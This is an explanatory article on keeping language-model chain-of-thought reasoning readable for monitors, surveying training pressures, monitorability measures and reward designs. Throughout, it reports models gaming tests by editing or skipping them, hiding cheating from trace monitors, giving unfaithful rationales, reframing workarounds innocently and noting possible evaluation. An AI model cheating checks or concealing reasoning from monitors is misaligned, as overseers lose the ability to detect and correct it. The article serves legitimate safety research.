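# Training designs that keep model reasoning legible as capability grows

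## Readable reasoning and the training pressures that erode it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers a question or takes an action. Researchers call this text the model's chain of thought (CoT), and a single example of it a trace. On a mathematics problem, a trace may contain two failed attempts and a correction. In an agent that edits code or uses a browser, it usually contains a plan. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, report that misbehaving models have often stated their intent in the trace, in phrases like "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". Developers therefore use other models to read the traces and flag suspicious ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released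 that September, describes such monitoring for all of the model's tool use, inside and outside the company.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes written reasoning as purely a capability measure that happened to be very good for safety. Because that benefit was accidental, further training can remove it, and researchers have proposed a range of designs to prevent this. Judging those designs requires some knowledge of how models come to produce written reasoning.

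### How a model comes to reason in writing

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. To produce a token, the model turns the text so far into vectors (long lists of numbers) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them. Current frontier models probably have around a hundred layers, according to Astral Codex Ten. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. The software then draws a token using these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs another forward pass on the extended text to produce the next token.

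In pretraining, the first large stage of training, developers adjust the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it written by people. The result, called a base model, can already imitate how people write when they work something out.

Reasoning models are then trained with reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a number or a piece of code that must pass tests. In a typical version, the model writes several traces for the same problem, each ending in an answer, and the checker awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The update raises the probability of every token in the traces that scored above the group's average and lowers it in the others. Because the reward depends only on the answer, a trace full of private abbreviations scores the same as a clear one that reaches the same answer. A verbal tic that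 appears in several successful traces can also become more probable, along with the steps that led to the right answer.

Korbak and colleagues compare the trace in this setting to the network's activations, the internal numbers that a forward pass computes, because training shapes both only through what they contribute to a rewarded answer. This partly helps monitoring, since an ungraded trace doesn't face the pressure to look helpful and harmless that ordinary outputs do. But training also puts no particular pressure on the trace to stay readable.

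A common brake is a penalty for straying from the starting point. In place of the reward alone, training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for writing text $y$ in response to problem $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from before RL began. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x))$ over text that the model in training writes, and $\beta$ sets how much the divergence costs. Take $\beta = 0.01$, and a word to which the frozen copy gives probability 0.001 where the trained model gives 0.5. Each use of the word adds about $0.01 \times \ln 500$, or 0.06, to the bill. Twenty such words in one trace cost more than the single point that a correct answer brings.

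The penalty discourages strange vocabulary, but it does far less to prevent ordinary sentences from being used in an unusual sense, because the frozen copy gives those sentences high probability too. A developer who wants more from RL can also weaken the penalty by lowering $\beta$, or remove it by setting $\beta$ to zero.

Real training recipes are more complicated than this outline. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT* surveys what the makers of downloadable models disclose about their training. Some recipes start with supervised training on long example traces before RL, and some use separate pipelines for mathematics and agentic work. The pressures on the trace may then differ between the two, and the details are often unclear. This is a problem because much of the research on traces uses mathematics and multiple-choice questions, while monitors are meant mostly for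 agents.

### One trace and five properties

People often ask whether a chain of thought is "readable" or "honest" as if that were one question. A small invented case helps to pull it apart. A purchasing assistant must choose between two suppliers for 240 units, and the request mentions in passing that the manager likes Northfield. The model writes:

> Northfield costs 240 × 3.10 = 744, plus 60 for delivery, which comes to 804. Easton costs 240 × 3.25 = 780, with free delivery. Northfield is the better choice because getting the delivery two days sooner is worth the extra 24.

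Suppose an experimenter deletes the remark about the manager, reruns the model many times, and finds that it nearly always picks Easton.

Legibility is how well a reader can understand the written reasoning and find errors in it. It is high here because anyone can redo the sums. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the output appears in the text. It is also high, because the written steps lead from the prices to the choice without a gap. Shortening the trace to "N 744+60, E 780, 2d, N" would make it less legible but barely change its coverage. If the trace were instead "Northfield looks like the better choice overall", it would be about as legible as the original but leave out more of the reasoning.

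Faithfulness is how accurately the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. This trace has low faithfulness because it gives delivery times as the reason, when the manager's preference tipped the decision. Even careful reading would not reveal this, so the experimenter had to change the input and watch the output.

Monitorability is how well an observer can identify properties of the model's behaviour, here from its chain of thought. It depends on which property the observer cares about. An observer can tell at once from the trace whether the model registered that Easton was cheaper. But the trace is useless for telling whether flattery of the manager swayed the model, or worse than useless, since it contains a plausible alternative explanation.

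The remaining property, controllability, is how well a model can change the form or content of its chain of thought when told to. To measure it, a tester has to give the model an instruction, such as to reason without mentioning delivery, and check whether the model follows it. High controllability is a warning sign, because a model that can change its reasoning text on request may also be able to change it to get past a monitor.

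These properties need different kinds of measurement. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring legibility and coverage by giving a fixed prompt to any capable language model, which is easy enough to repeat throughout development. Measuring faithfulness requires interventions like the deleted remark. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes the best-known example, from Anthropic in April 2025. Researchers slipped hints about the answer into test questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Exame also reports later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written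 steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

To measure monitorability, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built a suite with three kinds of test. In the first, the experimenters change something in the model's surroundings, and a monitor must tell whether the change influenced the answer. In the second, the model solves problems with few possible solution paths, and the monitor must say which steps the model took. In the third, the monitor must predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether the code cheats its tests. The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches times the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% gets 0.72, and one that flags everything gets zero. *Evaluating chain-of-thought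 monitorability*, OpenAI's introduction to this work for a general audience, concludes that reading the trace can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor.

### Why the text is readable, and what would end that

Current models' reasoning is readable because they are first trained to imitate human text and because long calculations have to pass through written tokens. Korbak and colleagues combine these reasons in the externalized reasoning property: for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer (the standard architecture) must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there.

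Words in a model's reasoning keep their ordinary meanings because the model learned them by imitating human text. It enters RL with habits learned from text in which "subtract" means subtract, and building on those habits is usually the easiest way to earn reward. But rewarding correct answers does not protect these habits. Korbak and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models trained on outcomes drifted away from legible English, and they note that nearly all training pressure used to come from data that people had written or judged. That share shrinks as developers spend more on RL with automatic checkers. With enough of this optimisation, or with training that gives familiar words new meanings, readers would no longer be able to assume that the words in the reasoning mean what they normally do.

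Models need to write out long chains of dependent steps because of how the network is laid out. During generation, information moves up the layers and from earlier positions in the text to later ones, but never back down. A result that appears in the top layer can reach the bottom layers only after the model has turned it into a token. If a calculation has more dependent steps than the layers can perform in one pass, the model must write something partway through and continue from what it wrote. One token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most about 18 bits, whereas the vector behind it holds thousands of numbers.

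This premise fails for any task short enough for the model to finish within its layers, and the number of such tasks grows as models learn to do more in each forward pass. New architectures can also make it false, for instance by sending vectors back through the same layers before any token appears, as OpenAI does in GPT-6 Astra. Even where the premise holds, it guarantees only that some of the reasoning goes through the text, and the incriminating part might be the part that fits inside the network. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the *necessity* of thinking out loud on hard tasks from a *propensity* to do so on easier ones, and they consider only necessity a possible basis for reliable detection. They leave open whether the gravest harms need difficult reasoning.

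The supplier example can go wrong in three ways. In drift, the reasoning text gradually moves away from ordinary language, without any aim to conceal, and might end up as "N 744 60 overlook 804 E 780 vantage sooner N". A reader can see that something is wrong with the text. In encoded reasoning, the model uses text to carry a meaning that a reader wouldn't see. The trace might say in perfect English that Northfield has a solid reputation, when the model uses that phrase to stand for the manager's preference. The trace would still get an excellent legibility score. In latent reasoning, the model compares the suppliers in its internal vectors and writes only "Northfield" or nothing at all. An empty trace is easy to spot, but a reader can't tell whether the problem was trivial or the model reasoned without writing it down.

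Several training pressures push towards these outcomes, and Korbak and colleagues group them by source. Scaling up outcome-based RL makes drift more likely. Grading the trace directly, whether for brevity, style or inoffensive content, can make it less faithful, and a length penalty may teach a model to skip the steps a monitor needs. Training the final answer to please can also change the trace indirectly, because the same weights write both. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* demonstrates that training against a monitor can have this effect even when the monitor has no access to the trace. If developers read traces to find the training environments that models cheat in, and then patch those environments, the cheating that survives over many training runs will tend to be the kind that doesn't show up in the traces.

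It is harder to say how strong these pressures are in practice. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes the earlier evidence on whether RL harms monitorability as inconsistent. RL on checkable answers clearly does not destroy monitorability by itself, since it produced the models whose traces proved so useful in 2025.

### How far the erosion has gone

Models used to be bad at controlling their own reasoning text, which was reassuring, but recent OpenAI models are much better at it. CoT-Control, a test suite from March 2026, measures this ability with over 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an established benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning trace, such as avoiding certain keywords, writing only in lower case, or ending every sentence with a given word. Long traces are harder to control than short ones, so OpenAI compares its models at matched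 lengths. On traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. The rate rose for all eight types of instruction and on all three question-answering benchmarks that OpenAI used.

The examples in the system card show the change more clearly than the percentages do. On a physics question with the instruction to alternate upper and lower case, GPT-5.5 filled much of its trace with text about whether to comply, then failed to. Astra complied from the first letter and solved the problem in fewer words. On a history question about a nickname, the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, then gave the right answer. That trace is legible but contains none of the reasoning behind the answer. However, recalling a nickname takes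 little reasoning, so the example shows that an instruction can turn off Astra's tendency to write out its reasoning. It doesn't show what would happen on a problem that Astra could not solve without writing.

The card is more reassuring on that point. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide its reasoning inside ordinary text about something else when a task requires it to reason in writing.

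Monitorability still fell, including in tests where nobody asked the model to hide anything. Most of the gap between Astra and Sol comes from Astra's shorter traces, which leave out or weaken the evidence, and from its larger number of empty or nearly empty traces. When longer traces of matched length are compared, the gap largely closes in several test environments. It persists in a test of destructive actions and in a health test where the experimenters' intervention shifts the answers but the trace gives a rationale that looks independent of it. The wording also differs somewhat. On coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, Astra often described its workaround as normal code modularisation, while Sol wrote more openly about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate obfuscation. Of the three ways to lose readable reasoning, Astra's record points mainly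 to reasoning that is no longer written down, with a little drift in language and no sign yet of a code.

Astra's ability to work without writing out its reasoning fits this picture. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, with no chain of thought, the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the benchmark has too few tasks long enough to test Astra. OpenAI cites the UK's AI Security Institute for the view that this time horizon may have grown about tenfold. When Astra works this way, a monitor has no reasoning to read and can check only the record of the model's actions.

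According to OpenAI, controllability jumped especially over the course of RL, which had not happened with earlier models, and it rose together with the ability to work without a chain of thought. The company is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of traces was involved, and quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain the difference. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* objects that this leaves out the pretraining data, which may now contain many examples of AI labs monitoring chains of thought. The objection is fair, but the effect of that data has not yet been measured. The reason controllability rose with the ability to work without a chain of thought may simply be that a model that can reach the answer without the trace can write anything in it.

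In November 2026 the company followed up with a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), which examined how pretraining, architecture, RL and model-generated data affect controllability and capability without a chain of thought. Better pretraining and some architectural changes raised capability without a chain of thought, while RL and training on model-generated data could raise controllability. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale towards more intelligent systems. The architecture finding is in slight tension with September's system card. The two statements don't contradict each other because they concern different quantities, but the card also reports that these quantities rise together, so architecture could still matter indirectly.

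The pretraining result is the hardest to design around. The usual yardstick for a base model is perplexity, defined over a text of $T$ tokens as

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity means better prediction. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that when a base model has lower perplexity, the models developers later build from it tend to be more capable without a chain of thought. One possible mechanism is that textbooks often print an answer without the working, and a network that predicts such an answer well must do the working inside a forward pass.

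OpenAI's published perplexity figures suggest why reasoning became harder to monitor when it did. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then steady improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. In the years when monitoring looked most promising, progress came mainly from RL and longer reasoning, which led models to write out more of their work. Pretraining gains have since resumed, and they let models do more of that work without writing it out. Comparing one company's successive models can't isolate the cause, since data, architecture and RL changed as well, and Mowshowitz notes that different tokenizers and datasets make perplexity hard to compare between model families. But developers are unlikely to give up lower perplexity to preserve monitoring, because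 lowering it is the purpose of pretraining.

All these numbers are proxies, as Pachocki and colleagues stress about their own two. Capability without a chain of thought measures what a model could do unseen, but a model that could do a task silently may still write out its reasoning. CoT-Control mostly tests obedience to harmless instructions about form and wording. It is much harder to hide a plan while using the same text to work it out, and Astra apparently can't do this despite scoring 60.9%. A low score could mean either that a model can't comply or that it can but tends not to. Monitorability scores depend on the monitor as much as on the model, and OpenAI traced several apparent differences between Astra and Sol to monitors that misjudged a case. The evaluation group Apollo Research also found that Astra wrote that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning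 setting and 50.6% at the maximum, so its behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

More text does not always help the reader. Exame describes a simulation by the UK institute in which the newer GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records containing a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The number of records and the reason for the decline in detection are undisclosed. The institute warns that models of one family may share blind spots. A plausible rationale in the trace could also lead a monitor to dismiss actions it would otherwise have found suspicious. Whatever the cause, the result counts against judging a design by how pleasant its traces are to read.

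Any proposal to keep reasoning readable should be judged on three criteria. The first is how much capability it sacrifices. Researchers call the loss from requiring legible reasoning or solutions the legibility tax, and a design with a large tax will struggle to compete with one that skips the requirement, particularly now that models can do so much without writing. The second is whether the design resists drift, so that the text stays in ordinary language after far more RL than the experimenters had the resources to run. The third is whether it resists encoding, in which familiar sentences carry private meanings. A design can resist drift well and encoding badly. For example, a penalty for straying from the starting model strongly discourages odd words but does almost nothing to prevent encoding.

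## Rewarding readable reasoning directly

The simplest way to keep a trace readable is to make readability part of the reward. Instead of a score for the answer alone, the model receives

$$R = r_{\text{task}}(y) + \lambda\, r_{\text{text}}(c)$$

where $y$ is the final answer, $c$ is the chain of thought, and $\lambda$ sets how much the text counts. The effect depends mostly on what $r_{\text{text}}$ measures. Take the purchasing assistant that chose Northfield to please the manager and gave delivery times as its reason. A reward on form might check that the trace is in English, and it would give that trace full marks. A reward on content takes points off for stated bad intentions, so the model would lose points for admitting that it wanted to please the manager. A reward on usefulness to a monitor would add points for the same admission, because a monitor could then work out what tipped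 the choice.

### Keeping the trace in one language

The best-known reward on form comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a first model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason through RL on checkable answers, with no prior examples of written reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, the company began with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and then added a language-consistency reward during RL:

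$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

DeepSeek added this fraction to the rest of the reward. A 500-word trace with 50 Chinese words scores 0.9. If a correct answer is worth one point, using Chinese for a tenth of the words increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

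The KL penalty was too weak to keep the reasoning readable. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the frozen copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed drift but didn't limit the total. In a trial on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency gradually fell without the language reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and coding scores slightly lower, which DeepSeek accepted for the sake of readability.

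Later studies found a larger legibility tax, mostly for languages other than English. According to *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), RL on answers pulls reasoning back towards the language that dominated pretraining, so a reward for any other language has to counteract this. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, measured the loss of accuracy in an 8-billion-parameter model. With RL on correctness alone, the model solved 41.6% of French mathematics problems in the test set and wrote 6.5% of its reasoning steps in French. A bonus of 0.1 for reasoning in French raised the share of French steps to 96.5% and lowered accuracy to 35.0%.

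Much of that loss seems to come from the abrupt switch. Wang and colleagues also tried a gradual version, which started from a model that already mixed the two languages. At first, a correct trace earned the bonus if at least 10% of its steps were in French. Whenever 90% of correct traces met this threshold, it rose by ten points, up to 95%. The resulting model wrote 98.0% of its steps in French and solved 42.6% of the problems. In Thai, accuracy was 39.9% without a language reward, 29.8% with the plain bonus and 37.6% with the gradual one.

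Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison in *GRPO Beyond English*. They used GRPO, the RL method outlined earlier that compares several traces for the same problem, to train nine small models in up to eleven languages. They rewarded some for reasoning in English and others for reasoning in the question's language. The bonus was half the reward for a correct answer, and only correct answers could earn it. With both rewards, models reasoned in the rewarded language more than 90% of the time on the languages used in training. Reasoning in the question's language lowered accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model, and by 6.6 points when training mixed all the languages. Accuracy fell far more in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French or German. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports the same pattern,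 with the largest losses in languages rare in the training data.

Dobler and colleagues used the question-language reward only where a model already reasoned in the question's language in at least 2.5% of its traces, since RL can reinforce only what a model sometimes does. English is usually enough for oversight, and most models already reason best in it. The performance loss from keeping reasoning readable to a monitor is therefore probably closer to DeepSeek's slight loss on coding than to the losses in Thai.

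A language reward prevents only the kind of drift that it measures. R1 was trained with the language reward, yet *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which tested 14 models, found that R1 often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into its traces before giving a coherent answer. The drifted supplier trace, "N 744 60 overlook 804 E 780 vantage sooner N", would score close to 1 as English. Wang and colleagues found that their step-by-step count was harder to game than an existing method that judged the language of the response as a whole. Neither method protects against encoded reasoning, because counting English words doesn't show how the model uses them.

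A language model could judge readability more broadly, but the model in training can learn to fool it. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes an experiment that instead rewarded a small model for correct answers whose reasoning did *not* look like human mathematics. The model sometimes learned to fool the judge. With a stronger judge, RL failed to find reasoning that was both illegible and helpful, even after about 4,000 steps and a billion tokens. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that useful private languages are hard for RL to find, at least in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

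### Penalising bad intentions

Rewards on the content of reasoning have a much worse record. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to monitor a frontier model for cheating while training it on coding tasks. Two tricks spread to nearly every training environment: ending the program before all the tests ran, and raising an exception that skipped the tests. A monitor with access to the reasoning traces caught 95% of these cases, while one with access to only the actions and outputs caught 60%. This success raised the question of whether the monitor could also be used to train the model not to cheat.

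To find out, the researchers trained a less advanced model on tasks where it had to make failing tests pass. They told it not to edit the tests but left it able to do so. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the tests as the model left them but failed the original ones. This gave them a measure of cheating that didn't depend on the monitor. In the baseline run, the reward depended only on passing the tests. The model increasingly cheated and wrote openly about it, so a GPT-4o monitor that read only the trace caught nearly every case. In the second run, a solution earned the reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor did not flag the trace.

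With the penalty, the second model produced more genuine solutions than the baseline and cheated less throughout training. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In a typical trace, the model discussed sensible ways to fix the code and which files to look at, then edited a test so that the test would pass trivially.

This happens because, under the combined reward, a model that cheats and writes about it gets nothing, while one that cheats without mentioning it gets as much as one that solves the problem. On a hard problem, silent cheating is the easiest of these to learn. Early in training, the model trained with the penalty solved more problems than the baseline and cheated no more. When the researchers let the monitor reject solutions until one passed, the rate of accepted cheating began to climb about a quarter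 of the way through training. A developer could stop there, but would need an independent measure of cheating to detect that point, because the traces would seem to keep improving.

The setup made concealment easy because the monitor could not see the actions and editing a test takes little planning. Baker and colleagues note that more complex cheating may still require explicit reasoning, but they expect this to become less true as models do more without writing out their reasoning.

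Developers also apply this kind of pressure outside experiments. For R1, DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model graded only the final summary, but its harmlessness reward model graded the whole response, including the reasoning. OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning traces, and in 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally broken the policy. A new automated scan found that, in some training runs, the models that scored outputs also had access to the chain of thought. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two mini models. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the traces in 8% of RL episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

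OpenAI found no clear damage. Graders that saw the trace gave much the same scores as graders that didn't, and monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. The company also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on its score. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees, and its author estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the added concern.

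The remaining worry is that the grading changed rare traces. If GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected traces and the grader marked down only those, the model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while every average that OpenAI checked stayed the same. The review considers it unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the grading taught the models to suppress such mentions, but can't rule it out because the training runs are so large. The affected grader scored only 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories, and seeing the trace may have changed only 1% of those scores. In a run of ten trillion tokens, Redwood Research's rough guess, seeing the trace would still have changed the scores for 1.5 billion tokens.

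### Predicting which rewards do damage

The cases so far suggest that rewarding a model for reasoning in English is fairly safe, but penalizing it for stating bad intentions is not. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a general rule, which assumes that the trace starts out transparent. They separate the part of the reward that depends only on the output from the part that depends only on the text of the trace. The output reward shapes the computation, because the model has to do whatever produces a good answer, while the text reward shapes the words in the trace. The two rewards conflict if a trace can't score well and still describe that computation.

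The two rewards are *aligned* if high-scoring text leads the model to compute better answers, as with a reward for logically sound steps. They are *orthogonal* if a trace can both describe the computation and score well. A reward for writing in capitals is orthogonal, since a model can write in capitals that it is about to cheat. The rewards are *in conflict* if no trace can do both, so the model has to give up either some reward or its transparency.

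One of the researchers' two test tasks was to track a coin through a series of flips. An invented trace for such a problem might read:

> The coin starts heads up. Ana flips it, so it is tails. Ben leaves it. Cleo flips it, so it is heads. Dev flips it, so it is tails.

A strict length penalty favours a trace like "01101". The digits still record the coin's state after each person's turn, so the model can work out the right answer from them. But a monitor can no longer tell whether the model is reasoning about a coin, because the digits could stand for anything. The penalty has destroyed legibility and left coverage mostly intact. A penalty that applied only beyond 60 words would not have changed the original trace. The damage therefore depends on how strict the penalty is for the task, so it isn't enough to know that a developer uses one.

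In the experiments, monitorability collapsed under rewards that the researchers had classified as in conflict, and stayed high under the others. The second task, in which the model inserted backdoors into code, gave the same result. Rewards in conflict were also much harder for the models to learn, which may explain why some earlier attempts to provoke hidden reasoning failed.

The rule also fits evidence from outside these experiments. The penalty that Baker and colleagues used is in conflict, because a trace that describes editing the tests cannot get past the monitor. A reward for reasoning in English is orthogonal for a model that reasons well in English, but a reward for reasoning in Swahili is closer to conflict for a model that reasons poorly in Swahili. Dobler and colleagues found larger losses in the Swahili case, which is consistent with the rule, although they measured accuracy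 and not monitorability.

Length penalties have a more mixed record outside the coin task. In January 2026, participants in SPAR, a research mentorship programme, reported training small models with token budgets. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.002 for each token above or below the budget. They hoped to produce compressed reasoning that worked but that people couldn't read, and they largely failed. With a budget of 50 tokens on every problem, the model mostly stopped doing useful work and learned to write exactly 50 tokens. A milder scheme with gradually shrinking budgets cut accuracy from a peak of 80% to 47%, and the traces remained generally legible. In these experiments the penalties reduced capability instead of producing a private code, though larger models may have more room to compress their reasoning.

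There is also anecdotal evidence that an orthogonal reward can go wrong. A developer training a 4-billion-parameter model on forecasting questions wanted to stop its traces from shrinking, so he penalised any that were much shorter or longer than about 1,000 tokens. The traces filled up with strange, half-grammatical prose. He no longer has the logs, so this is weak evidence. A clear 1,000-token argument about a forecast surely exists, but training didn't find it. So even when the rule shows that a good trace is possible, RL may not produce one.

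A larger problem is that classifying a reward requires knowing what the model is computing. A penalty for stating bad intentions is orthogonal if the model doesn't have such intentions and in conflict if it does, but researchers read the traces to find out whether it has them. The rule therefore can't settle the question about OpenAI's accidental grading.

Legibility rewards face a similar difficulty over time, since they are safe only as long as plain language can express the computation that earns the most reward. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that GPT-6 Astra plans its moves in a set of puzzle games in an algebraic shorthand it invented. If such shorthand is the better tool, demanding full sentences could lead a model to write sentences that are no longer the reasoning it uses to solve the problem. A legibility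 reward that was orthogonal at the start of training would then be in conflict by the end. The rule can help rule out bad rewards, but it can't guarantee that a legibility reward will stay safe as the model improves.

### Rewarding disclosure

A developer can also reverse the incentive in Baker and colleagues' experiment and reward the model for revealing what influenced it. MacDermott and colleagues, who compared several RL variants in 2025, found only limited gains from rewarding monitorability directly. A recipe from October 2026 did better. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, built pairs of prompts that differ in one planted influence, such as a suggested answer, an extra medical finding, or pressure to deceive. A frozen language model judges each response twice. As outcome verifier, it sees only the final answer and decides whether that answer is the one the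 influence points to. As monitor, it sees only the trace and decides whether the model openly gives the influence as its reason and commits to that outcome. The two verdicts together set the reward:

| | Trace admits the influence | Trace does not admit it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the influence | 4 points | minus 2 points |
| Answer does not follow it | minus 2 points | 0 points |

Under Baker and colleagues' penalty, silent misbehaviour earned full reward. Here it loses two points, and a false confession loses two as well.

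Measuring the benefit takes some care, because a model may give the suggested answer for reasons of its own. Suppose it gives that answer 80% of the time with the suggestion and 20% without. At least three quarters of the cases with the suggestion, $q = (0.8 - 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75$, are then ones that the suggestion caused. If the monitor flags a share $s$ of all these cases, the share $r$ of the caused ones that it flags lies between two bounds:

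$$\max\left(0, \frac{s+q-1}{q}\right) \le r \le \min\left(1, \frac{s}{q}\right)$$

With $s = 0.6$, the true figure could be anywhere from 47% to 80%. The usual monitorability score uses the upper bound, so it can overstate a model's monitorability. Fu and colleagues report scores using both the lower and upper bounds, each multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that the monitor correctly identifies as uninfluenced.

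The researchers trained three models and tested them with monitors not used in training. Mistral Small 3.2 gained the most, with its score rising from 46 to 76 out of 100 on the upper bound and from 37 to 62 on the lower bound. With the same monitor, Qwen3.5-9B gained less than one point on either bound. For Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning without RL on a fixed set of traces that explained the influence well worked better than training with the reward, according to two of the three monitors. The researchers tuned the fine-tuning method more heavily, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but disclosure may not require an RL reward on the trace.

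An example from the paper shows what the training changes. The prompt is a request for help marketing a VPN app that secretly collects user data, with a warning that downloads will suffer unless the description stresses privacy. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B wrote that it must refuse to deceive anyone, then advertised the app as private. After training, it wrote that it was following the pressure for downloads despite the deception, and again advertised the app as private. Its behaviour had not improved, but the monitors now caught it every time.

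The reward may even encourage misbehaviour, because openly admitted deception earns four points and ignoring the pressure to deceive earns none. A developer could use this recipe to build a test model that shows its influences, but would need to change the rewards before using it on a product. Fu and colleagues did not test models instructed to hide their reasons, and their main results do not show whether the training reduces capability. Other researchers reward a trace for the information it carries about the answer, instead of judging confessions.

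### What happens when nobody rewards the text

Whether any of these rewards is worth its risks depends on how RL changes the trace without them. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models with rewards only for correctness and format. Monitorability usually rose quickly at first and then levelled off. With training data from every domain, the score rose by up to 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by another 0.09 in the next 500. With only mathematics data, it rose by 0.11 and then fell by 0.04.

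The choice of problems mattered a great deal. Tasks that require following detailed instructions helped most, even as a separate stage at the end. For Qwen3-4B, adding such a stage raised the best score from 0.54 to 0.64. This approach is attractive because it doesn't need a judge to assess the reasoning. However, better task performance did not reliably bring better monitorability. Xiong and colleagues also attribute the gains mainly to more predictable responses and closer attention to the prompt, so a monitor may find the reasoning easier to use even though the answers don't depend on it any more than before.

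Drift can also begin without any reward on the text. When the SPAR participants sampled tokens more randomly during training, words like "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" appeared in the middle of arithmetic. When they rewarded models for moving away from the frozen copy, the models often solved the problem in clear language and then added hundreds of meaningless characters. In both cases, the odd text seemed to do nothing, and the reasoning around it stayed readable.

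The evidence from larger models is less encouraging. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, accuracy dropped sharply when a model had to continue from only the legible parts of its trace, which suggests that the illegible parts were useful. But removing them also leaves text unlike what the model would normally write, and this alone could lower accuracy. Across repeated attempts at the same question, less legible traces were no more likely to reach the right answer. The model may therefore have come to rely on illegible text that works no better than plain language. If so, rewarding plain language before that reliance develops should reduce accuracy only slightly.

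### Leaving the trace alone or rewarding it a little

Baker and colleagues advise developers to leave the chain of thought unrestricted and keep it for monitoring. If users need to see the reasoning, a separate model can write them a clean summary. They also advise developers to accept somewhat weaker or more expensive models in exchange, which they call a monitorability tax. This advice looks right for rewards on content, since those rewards give the most misleading results in the cases where monitoring matters most.

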